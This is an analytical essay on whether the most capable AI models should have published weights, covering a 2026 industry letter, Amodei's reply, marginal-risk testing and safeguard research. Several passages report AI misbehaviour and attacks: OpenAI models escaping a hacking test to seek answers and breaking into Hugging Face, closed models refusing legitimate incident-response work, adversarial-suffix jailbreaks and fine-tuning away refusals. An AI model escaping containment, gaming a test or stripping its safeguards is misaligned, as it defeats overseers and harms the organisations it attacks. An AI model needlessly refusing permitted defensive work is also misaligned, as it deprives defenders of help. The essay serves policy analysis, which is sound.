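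In the letter on Nvidia's site, the signatories warn that closed models may "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They argue that open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They cite open-source software as proof that openness can be more secure than secrecy. Zuckerberg writes in his essay that openness lets more people spot vulnerabilities and harden the system, and that everyone can then easily upgrade to the repaired version.

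Programmers call this idea "many eyes", after Eric Raymond's remark in the 1990s that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow. It has a mixed record even for ordinary code. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unreported for about two years, until 2014. Few people had examined the code, although it was public. Once researchers found the flaw, however, they could point to the faulty lines, and the project issued a repaired version within days.

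Each of Zuckerberg's steps is harder with weights than with source code. Someone can sometimes find a mistake in source code by reading it, but nobody can do that with a trillion numbers. Researchers have to experiment by recording the model's intermediate calculations, searching for inputs that make it misbehave, or altering some of the weights to see what changes. Having the weights makes these experiments possible, but the work is slow and specialised, and finding no fault is weak evidence that there is none.

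Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can change a line of code and let others check the change, but a model is usually repaired with more training, which may alter unrelated behaviour and calls for new tests. Upgrading is the weakest step. People who don't update their software mostly endanger themselves and their customers. But the problem with a model may be that it gives dangerous help, and the person who wants that help has every reason to keep the old version.

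Some discoveries have still depended on open weights. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for nonsensical-looking strings that would make a chatbot comply with a harmful request when added to the request. Trying strings at random would have been hopeless, but the researchers had the weights of Vicuna, an open model, so they could calculate which changes to a string were likely to make a compliant answer more probable. They tested the most promising changes, kept the one that worked best and repeated the process. The resulting strings also worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

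This is good evidence for premise 2. Researchers used open weights to find a weakness in closed models, and they told the companies behind those models before publishing. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, since an attacker could use the same method and rehearse on the same open model. Vicuna was also a small model, well behind the best systems of its day, so the research needed only the weights of a reasonably capable model, not those of the strongest one.

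Outsiders can also learn a lot about a model without its weights. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* reports that researchers at Amazon gave Anthropic's closed Fable 5 some code with known and planted flaws and asked the model to fix it. They assembled the output by hand into scripts that test the repairs. The US government treated the result as a serious failure of the model's safeguards, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to assess the work, thought it was ordinary and valuable defensive use. Whoever was right, outsiders needed only access to the model to find the behaviour and argue about it in public.

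A developer could also let researchers examine the weights in confidence. That would allow the deeper experiments without a public release, but the developer would choose the researchers and could end their access after an embarrassing result. Publishing the weights lets researchers work independently of the developer, and how much that matters depends on how much the reader trusts the developer to choose them.

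### Defence without a vendor's permission

The argument from defence has the best recent example behind it:

- Premise 1: Attackers have capable AI and ignore the rules on its use.
- Premise 2: Defenders need comparable models at short notice, for work that can look like an attack.
- Premise 3: Closed vendors' safeguards block some of that work.
- Conclusion: Capable models should exist in a form that no vendor can refuse to a defender.

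From 9 to 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. It got in through the software that processes uploaded datasets, according to the company's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agent used one weakness in that software to read files containing passwords and access keys, and another to run its own code. It then moved further into the company's network.

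The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they wanted AI agents to use it to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the material, which included real attack commands and malicious code, to frontier models through commercial interfaces. The vendors' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Drawing on the later timeline, Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

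Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. Hugging Face says this let it finish in hours an analysis that usually takes days, and that none of the attacker's data or the credentials in it left machines it controlled. In the fuller reconstruction that Schneier quotes, the team recovered about 17,600 actions and used open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the code that the agent had encrypted.

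The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. The company had been testing their hacking ability on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and the models had escaped from the test environment to look for the answers. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun its reconstruction with its own open-source models when the two companies made contact. This makes Hugging Face's account somewhat more credible, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to flatter open models while disclosing an embarrassing incident.

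The incident shows that a closed vendor's safeguards can obstruct legitimate defence and that a model on the defender's own machines can avoid the problem. People have drawn larger lessons from it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, as saying that open models allowed the work "without asking anyone's permission", and notes that his business depends on such models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American developers should not restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models will do. That is a reason to loosen the safeguards on closed models, which developers could do without publishing weights. Zuckerberg writes in his essay that Hugging Face relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities", but the company describes using GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack and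 does not credit it with the repairs.

Hugging Face's own disclosure was more careful than any of them. The company said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to check it before they need it.

Closed vendors can offer verified defenders fewer restrictions, and Anthropic was already doing so. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a refusal in April 2026 that came with an invitation to apply. The lowest tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October, covers incident response and malware analysis, and the company aims to decide on applications for it within two days. A security team that enrolled in advance could probably have done much of Hugging Face's analysis on Claude.

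The programme would not have replaced everything GLM-5.2 provided. The intrusion lasted about four and a half days, so a team that applied after noticing it could have lost nearly half that time. Applicants must prove their identity and, unless they have an exemption, let Anthropic retain their data. Even with an exemption, the team would have had to send the stolen credentials to someone else's servers. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still meet some refusals, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion.

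The case for publishing the *most* capable models is weaker. The attacking group included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the defenders, although Forlini cites a report that it was only about level with GPT-5.5, an older system. But reading an attacker's logs is presumably easier than carrying out the attack, and Hugging Face has expert staff and plenty of hardware. A model one step behind might fail at other defensive work, such as finding an unknown flaw before a stronger attacker does, though it is impossible to tell from one incident how often that would happen.

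The incident also cannot show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, which the letter's signatories assume but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes. In this case the defender used an open model and the attacker was a closed one. The incident does support the signatories' claim that being closed does not by itself make a model safe. But OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and cut off its own researchers' access to it, as Forlini reported, which no developer can do to a model the public has downloaded.

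### Competition and independence from one supplier

The economic argument needs fewer assumptions about the future of AI than the others:

- Premise 1: A customer who depends on one supplier is exposed to its prices, its changes of policy and its failures.
- Premise 2: When a developer publishes weights, many companies can host and adapt the same model, and customers can move between them or run it themselves.
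- Conclusion: Publication lowers prices and makes the supply of AI more reliable.

The letter's signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies could then build on advanced models without training their own or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". They expect more competition among model developers and in cloud services, chips and applications. They also say customers should be able to keep the data and specialised models they build up over the years.

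Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026 that a government order could cut off their access to its models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the White House issued a directive on 12 June to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed off for about three weeks, according to The Record. The cause was the technique from Amazon's research. Anthropic said that the technique also worked on other models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and that none of them faced comparable restrictions. The shutdown would not have affected a firm running K2.7 on its own machines.

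Holding the weights protects a customer more from the vendor than from the state. Officials could not have switched off a downloaded copy, but they could have banned its use, and most companies would have obeyed. A few weeks later, the White House was considering such a ban on Chinese models. A customer also still depends on the developer for the next version, which may have a stricter licence or never be released.

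Open models plausibly lower prices, but the effect is hard to measure. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Replit's president, Michele Catasta, says Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Replit sells programming tools that run on other companies' models. Amazon charges $3 per million output tokens for its open-weight Ergo, while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5. But the two models differ in capability, so the gap doesn't show how much of the saving comes from openness.

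Cheap open models also raise the question of who will pay for training. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that American developers have concentrated on closed systems to recover their costs. A company that publishes its weights must usually make the money elsewhere, from chips, cloud services or advertising. Open models would then come mostly from companies with another large business to support them, or from states, which would be a narrower market than the one the signatories describe.

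When the stakes are high, competition has a further drawback. On 28 July, four days after the letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published another, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes their concern as intense competitive pressure combined with accelerating progress. A strong open model adds to that pressure because it gives laboratories behind it a better starting point and those ahead of it a reason to hurry. A reader who thinks the race is already too fast may therefore see more competition as harmful, while agreeing that it would make ordinary AI services cheaper.

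The argument is strongest for models somewhat behind the frontier. The signatories recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using smaller, specialised models for the rest. Most customers could get the independence they want from good open models of that kind. But only an open model near the frontier would put pressure on the prices of the most capable models.

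### What the letter's signatories concede and what they gain

The letter appeared a week after Moonshot, a Chinese company, unveiled Kimi K3, while officials in Washington were talking about restrictions. Shepard points out that the letter does not mention China or Moonshot. The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Palantir, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and non-commercial supporters of open source such as the Linux Foundation. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and the copy on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page had about 270 by late August.

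OpenAI was missing from the first list of signatories but had joined by 28 July. Google, Amazon, SpaceX and the chip makers AMD and Intel also appear only on the longer list. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI and Google could sign without changing their own practice, because the letter opposes a ban but does not call on any company to publish its best model. The longer list is therefore evidence of how widely the industry dislikes a ban, but little evidence of how many of these companies want frontier weights to be public.

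The signatories concede that once a model is released, its weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They offer no solution to this, but argue that defenders need comparable models and that closed models can fail too. Closed models can indeed fail, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed in the same month, but their developers can correct some failures after release. Anthropic, for example, trained a new filter for Fable 5 that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Nobody can apply such a correction to every copy of a published model.

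This also undermines the letter's proposal that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for evidence is sensible when a regulator can withdraw the product afterwards. But published weights can't be withdrawn, and by the time somebody has demonstrated a harm, they have already been widely copied. That may be acceptable, given the benefits, if the worst a model can do is modest. For the most capable models it is the main difficulty, and the letter doesn't address it.

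Many of the signatories stand to make money from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, so every company that runs its own model is a potential customer. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large buyers of Nvidia's chips, are trying to rely less on those chips, which makes Nvidia's other customers more valuable. Replit gets cheaper models that it can adapt. She suggests that OpenAI may mainly want to discourage the government from deciding which models a company can offer.

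Meta's interest is less direct. Columbia Journalism Review pointed out in 2024 that, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, Meta had no cloud service to sell its models through, so it made sense to let cloud companies host Llama. Entrepreneur reports that Mark Zuckerberg gave the restrictions of Apple's platform as a major reason for pushing open source. Meta earns its money from advertising, which PPC Land notes he never mentions in the 2026 essay. If models become cheap, Meta loses much less than a company that sells access to them.

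None of this shows that the signatories are wrong. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models and would gain if its free competitors disappeared, although Amodei says that he opposes a ban. If such interests disqualified an argument, hardly anyone who builds these systems could join the debate. But they are a good reason to rely on what others can check rather than on a company's word. For example, several companies do host the same open models, and OpenAI has confirmed the outline of Hugging Face's story. Statements that go against the speaker's interest also deserve more weight, such as the signatories' concession about control and Hugging Face's refusal to condemn safeguards on hosted models.

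The signatories support their claim that openness may be among the most important paths to AI safety with an analogy to software. They give no figures or cases from AI, so for this claim readers have little to rely on except the signatories' word.

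## The case for keeping the most capable models closed

The July letter concedes that a developer cannot take back published weights. People who want the most capable models to stay closed see this as the central problem, and they were making that argument years before anyone had a large language model to publish.

### The first replies to OpenAI

OpenAI's founders announced their plan to distribute AI widely on 11 December 2015, and six days later the blogger Scott Alexander responded in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Elon Musk and Sam Altman had told a journalist that if everybody had AI, the well-meaning majority would restrain the occasional "Dr. Evil". Alexander was more worried about a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to trust it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any even race because skipping the tests saves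 time. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, and publishing each advance would let Dr. Amoral catch up.

Alexander compared OpenAI's plan to letting everyone build an atomic bomb. He imagined that people in 1920, afraid that one country would monopolise the bomb, invented a version anyone could build from car parts and posted the instructions to every household. If a badly built one destroyed half the planet, preventing the monopoly would not have been worth it.

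He wrote that this depends on two assumptions, that there will be a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human ability within weeks, and that powerful AI is difficult to control. He thought that if progress is slow and control is easy, OpenAI's approach makes the most sense, because many people will have similar AIs and the main question will be who owns them.

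Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, agreed with much of this. In a message quoted by Willison (2024), he accepted that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI gets closer. He still recommended sharing everything in the short term because it helped with recruitment.

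In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander. Hibbard wanted the public to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. His argument about the speed of takeoff started with the computing resources that the first human-level AI would need. The need for those resources is a fair point against the bomb analogy, since a household can't train a frontier model from instructions. It is a weaker point against the story of the two doctors, because Alexander gives Dr. Amoral a supercomputer.

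Alexander's first assumption has held up less well than his second. AI has improved quickly since 2015, but over many releases, with several companies close together, and people have had years to study weaker models before stronger ones arrived. A sudden jump could still come if AI takes over AI research, which concerned the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The second assumption was about control, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

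### Bostrom on losing the option to pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more cautious analysis in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), one that does not depend on a takeoff lasting only weeks. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code and research promptly. He asked how it would affect two problems: making advanced AI do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

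His main concern was that openness would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. Suppose a safety method takes six months to build and can be added only once the AI is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can add it and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead would finish four months behind. The same applies if the safe version runs much more slowly than the unsafe one, since only a developer with a comfortable lead can use the slower version and stay ahead.

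Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. If, for illustration, each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n developers, or about 14% with three and 64% with twenty. Real developers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but adding developers would very likely still raise the risk.

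On the second problem, Bostrom agreed with OpenAI that openness would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, but he doubted that many AIs would restrain one another for humanity's sake. He pointed out that competition among many humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet.

He also thought some openness was good. He thought developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals, and that outsiders may be better at spotting risks because people fool themselves about the safety of their own work more easily than about its performance. In the near term, he expected almost any openness to do more good than harm. A developer could therefore start open and close later, but a developer that keeps that option cannot credibly promise to share advanced AI, as OpenAI's later history illustrates.

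Published weights do less to narrow the gap between competing developers than the openness Bostrom had in mind, because they usually come without the training code or data. They matter more for misuse than for competition, because people can misuse a model without knowing how to build one.

### What changes when the weights leave the server

A hosted model and a published one may contain the same numbers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes three differences in what the developer can do after release.

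A company can change or switch off a hosted model for every user at once. After an open model is published, websites such as Hugging Face can remove its file. Bengio and colleagues think removal stops many casual wrongdoers, but determined ones can use copies that other people have kept.

Anyone with the weights can fine-tune away a model's refusals and run it without the separate filters a company uses on a hosted model. Özcan and colleagues add that people can weaken the safeguards by accident, when fine-tuning for a harmless purpose changes more than they intended and standard tests miss the change. Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

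**Monitoring.** A company that hosts a model can look for suspicious patterns across its customers' requests and close the accounts involved. Nobody can do this for downloaded copies, and licence terms are a weak substitute. According to Özcan and colleagues, Chinese military users allegedly worked with Meta's open models even though the licence forbade it.

Monitoring is also where the two sides' aims conflict most directly. A hospital can run a model on its own machines so that no vendor sees its patients' records, but a criminal who runs one locally gets the same privacy. If developers could monitor every copy, users would lose one of the main reasons to download a model.

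Together, the three differences mean that a developer has to get the decision right before publication. A company that keeps a model closed and later finds it harmless can still publish the weights, and the public has lost some months of use, but a company that publishes first cannot withdraw the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. That favours waiting when the possible harm is very large and testing could reveal it, but not when even a model's worst uses would do modest harm. Waiting also achieves little if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model.

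### Offence and defence

People who favour publication often reply that defenders would get the same model as attackers. Whether that is enough depends on how long each side needs to turn the model's help into results.

In computer security, defenders can sometimes keep up with attackers. An AI that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the software, and they may be able to release a fix within days. But owners of old equipment may take years to install the fix, and attackers can exploit the flaw until they do.

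The risk may be much worse in biology. Dario Amodei argues in his July statement, which Anthropic published, that sufficiently capable models may help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. Defence would take several years at best, he writes, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for and sped up the Covid-19 vaccines. AI might help scientists design a vaccine faster, but they would still have to test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it to billions. An attacker has no such obligations, so giving both sides the same model would help the attacker first.

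Bostrom had described the same pattern nine years earlier, using the example of an engineered microbe that is cheap to make but ruinously expensive to guard against. In a world with many independent actors, he expected someone to release it eventually, perhaps by accident. The outcome then depends on the worst user, so most users' good intentions are little help.

This is the strongest argument for keeping some models closed, but it assumes that an attacker's main difficulty is knowledge. If attackers mainly lack practical skill or materials, a model that explains everything perfectly may not add many attackers. Amodei presents the imbalance as a worry and wants rigorous testing before release to settle it.

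### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's statement appeared on 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company to stay out of the industry's campaign. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open models. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

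He named two dangers. The greater, in his view, is that an authoritarian government builds AI more powerful than America's and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. The lesser danger is that people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves behave in ways nobody intended. Open weights may increase this risk, but stopping American businesses from using them would not reduce it, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

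In place of a ban, he supports three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, the training of one company's model on large quantities of another's output.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

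He thinks the testing would have to be worldwide and include China to work. He believes China might agree because it also has an interest in preventing biological weapons. He speaks favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

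He does not ask for all frontier models to stay closed, so his position is narrower than its reputation. But a test that treats open and closed models alike could affect them very differently. If testers found that a closed model gave dangerous biological help, the developer could add filters, watch for misuse and perhaps release it anyway. The developer of an open model with the same ability would have to show that its safeguards hold after users alter the weights. Unless somebody finds safeguards that survive such changes, equal testing could keep the most dangerous open models off the market without a ban, which supporters would say is the purpose of the tests.

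### The marginal-risk test

Information about viruses and hacking was available long before chatbots, and closed models can also give harmful help, so a list of the harm somebody could do with an open model proves little. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) focuses on marginal risk, which is how much more harm people should expect if a developer publishes the model than if it doesn't.

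*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of the method. Here they are with the example of an amateur who wants to make a known virus:

1. *Specify the threat.* Who is the attacker, what do they want to do, and how would the model help? An amateur needs different help from a trained virologist.
2. *Work out the risk without open models.* The amateur already has search engines, textbooks, videos and perhaps a closed chatbot.
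3. *Examine the existing defences.* These might include checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, limits on laboratory access and the work of public health agencies.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Ideally, researchers would compare people who have the model with similar people who have only the resources in step 2.
5. *Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.* Sellers of DNA may be able to tighten their checks quickly, whereas vaccines take longer.
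6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* A result for amateurs, for instance, may not hold for experts.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found it insufficient to show how much risk open models added, though in some cases the added risk appeared low. They also found that researchers had often disagreed because they had examined different steps in assessing that risk and made different assumptions.

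The result depends heavily on the comparison in step 2. A closed model has filters and a company watching its use, so an attacker may not be able to get the same help from it as from a new open model of equal ability. If people compare the two on ability alone, the open model may seem to add no risk.

Comparing each release only with the one before can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose each of ten successive open models makes some disaster 10% more likely than it was before that release. Each model looks acceptable compared with the last, but after ten releases the disaster is about 2.6 times as likely as it was at the start. Bengio and colleagues give this kind of build-up as a reason for caution about the test. The remedy is to track absolute risk as well, meaning the total danger of a world in which the model is public.

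The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) bases how closely an open model is evaluated on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation, with outside auditors and continued monitoring, and one well below them would get a simpler check. This is sensible while the best closed models are not very dangerous. Once they are, an open model well below them could still be dangerous, so a fixed level of ability would be a better trigger for full testing.

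### OpenAI tries to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI made the most direct attempt by a developer at step 4 with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in August 2025. Companies had usually tested whether the released version of a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a determined attacker would change the model first. OpenAI's researchers therefore took the attacker's role. They imagined a skilled team with millions of dollars to spend on computing, which could retrain an existing model but not build one of that quality from scratch.

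The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and compared these with OpenAI's closed o3 and three Chinese open models.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and trailed it on the others. It was generally the strongest open model by a small margin. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It answered many written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

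The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, and every model failed completely on the simulated computer networks without hints from the researchers. The retrained model's mistakes were mostly general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was already public, without significantly advancing the frontier. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

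The study was right to test the model an attacker would have, though OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release. Some of its comparisons probably overstate what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the Chinese models the same extra training. The comparison with o3 understates what gpt-oss added, because for biology the researchers used a version of o3 without its refusals, as a stand-in for what a clever attacker might extract. Ordinary users had no such version, so publishing gpt-oss could give them help they could not easily get from o3.

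The researchers also had fairly small training sets and simple tools, and most of their tests measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They warned that successive open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if no single release was a clear step up.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model's test scores don't show whether a person can act on its advice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

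The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone on five tasks that simulated parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They received no instructions beyond the goal and safety training. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

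Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference is far too small to mean anything. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though chance could plausibly explain that too. The AI group also got further through nearly every stage of the work. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

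In the logs, the models gave usable step-by-step advice for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, which helps to explain why the effect was modest. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

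The success rates of 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group don't prove that AI didn't help. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do make it unlikely that those models give novices a very large benefit. The trial didn't measure how much they would help a trained biologist, who could recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do.

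### What the 2025 evidence can show about 2026 models

Bengio and colleagues estimated that open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that was still true in the summer of 2026, good open models were then roughly as capable as the closed models in the trial. The trial is therefore some evidence that these open models would not have turned many amateurs into competent virologists, if the amateurs had used them as the trial's novices used the closed ones.

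This evidence applies much less to the newest models. Axios reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models when it debuted in July 2026. Neither study included K3, which has more than twenty times as many weights as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI tested. People have also had another year of practice with AI, and software now lets models carry out longer jobs by themselves. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

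The hacking results are especially out of date. In August 2025, none of the models in OpenAI's study could get through a simulated network without hints. Eleven months later, a group of OpenAI's models broke into a real company. That was a failure of closed models, but if open models catch up within a year or so, the finding that gpt-oss was poor at hacking offers no reassurance about the newer ones. Researchers would have to repeat both the worst-case study and the laboratory trial on each new generation, and a trial that takes a summer can hardly keep up with the releases.

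Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a particular policy. They conclude that open weights help research and innovation, especially for people with few resources, and that for models too weak to be dangerous these benefits may outweigh the added risk. But they write that before publishing weights, developers should evaluate the risks, including what the model can do after someone has altered it. They also mention staged release, in which a developer gives the model to progressively larger groups while looking for problems. These conclusions support testing before publication, but evidence from 2025 cannot establish that the best models of 2026 are too dangerous to publish.

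### Closed models fail too

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to protect them from theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could strip out the safeguards just as a downloader can. Theft would at first give the model to one group rather than to everyone, so it would put the model in the hands of fewer amateur terrorists than publication would. But a hostile government that stole the model would be no less dangerous than one that downloaded it, and hostile governments are both the ​actors most able to steal a model and the ones that worry Amodei most.

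Criminals also misuse hosted models without stealing them, and Bengio and colleagues report that attempts to get around safeguards still often succeed. The advantage of hosting is that the company may notice misuse and respond. How large that advantage is depends on how well the company monitors use, which outsiders find hard to check.

The Hugging Face intrusion is a more awkward objection. Keeping the weights closed did not prevent it, because OpenAI lost control of its models during a test, before the question of release arose. But if the weights had been public, anyone could have run the same models outside a test environment. The incident therefore supports stricter control inside laboratories more than it supports publication. It still weakens Alexander's picture, in which the developer that keeps its work private is the careful Dr. Good. A closed laboratory can also be Dr. Amoral,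 and outsiders may not find out until a model escapes.

Critics also accuse closed laboratories of seeking regulatory capture, meaning government rules that protect established companies from competitors. Axios reports that David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Anthropic does have a commercial motive, and Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but he says this has never been his goal.

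His three proposals differ in how well they fit the charge. Action against distillation would directly protect Anthropic, because its competitors could no longer learn cheaply from its models. Chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, although they also follow from his fear of authoritarian governments. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but a large company can afford it more easily than a small one, and an open developer might find the tests harder to pass. The exemption for less capable models would spare most small developers, but it would do less for a company such as Moonshot, which publishes models close to the frontier and competes with Anthropic most directly.

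Profit cannot fully explain the argument for keeping the most capable models closed, since Alexander and Bostrom made it when they had no models to sell. But the profit motive is still a good reason not to let closed laboratories decide which open models are too dangerous. If governments require tests, someone without a product in the market should set the pass mark and publish the results for both closed and open models.

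## Whether safeguards can survive in weights anyone can change

To pass the tests Amodei proposes, the developer of a dangerous open model would need safeguards that survive retraining by strangers, so they would have to be built into the weights. Researchers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training models to resist later changes, and confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer deletes before release.

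### Why ignorance lasts longer than refusal

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, its long first stage of training on ordinary text. Refusals come from a much smaller amount of later training, called fine-tuning, on requests the model should turn down. This changes how the model responds to those requests but leaves intact most of what it learned about viruses, for example, so the knowledge is still there if somebody fine-tunes the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues' description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

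Adding knowledge that a model never had is harder than removing its refusals, because someone has to find accurate text on the subject and train the model on a lot of it.

Neither protection is permanent. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make undoing them laborious. Researchers therefore try to measure how much work it takes, usually by counting training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a small batch of text.

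### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran the most thorough public test of data filtering. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They gave one model all the data and trained the others on versions from which they had removed biology text that might help someone make a weapon.

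The researchers filtered the text in up to two stages. A program first searched every document for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen", and kept those with fewer than two, which were about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then classify the remaining documents by whether they were actually about the dangerous subjects. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, a little over 8% of the pretraining documents.

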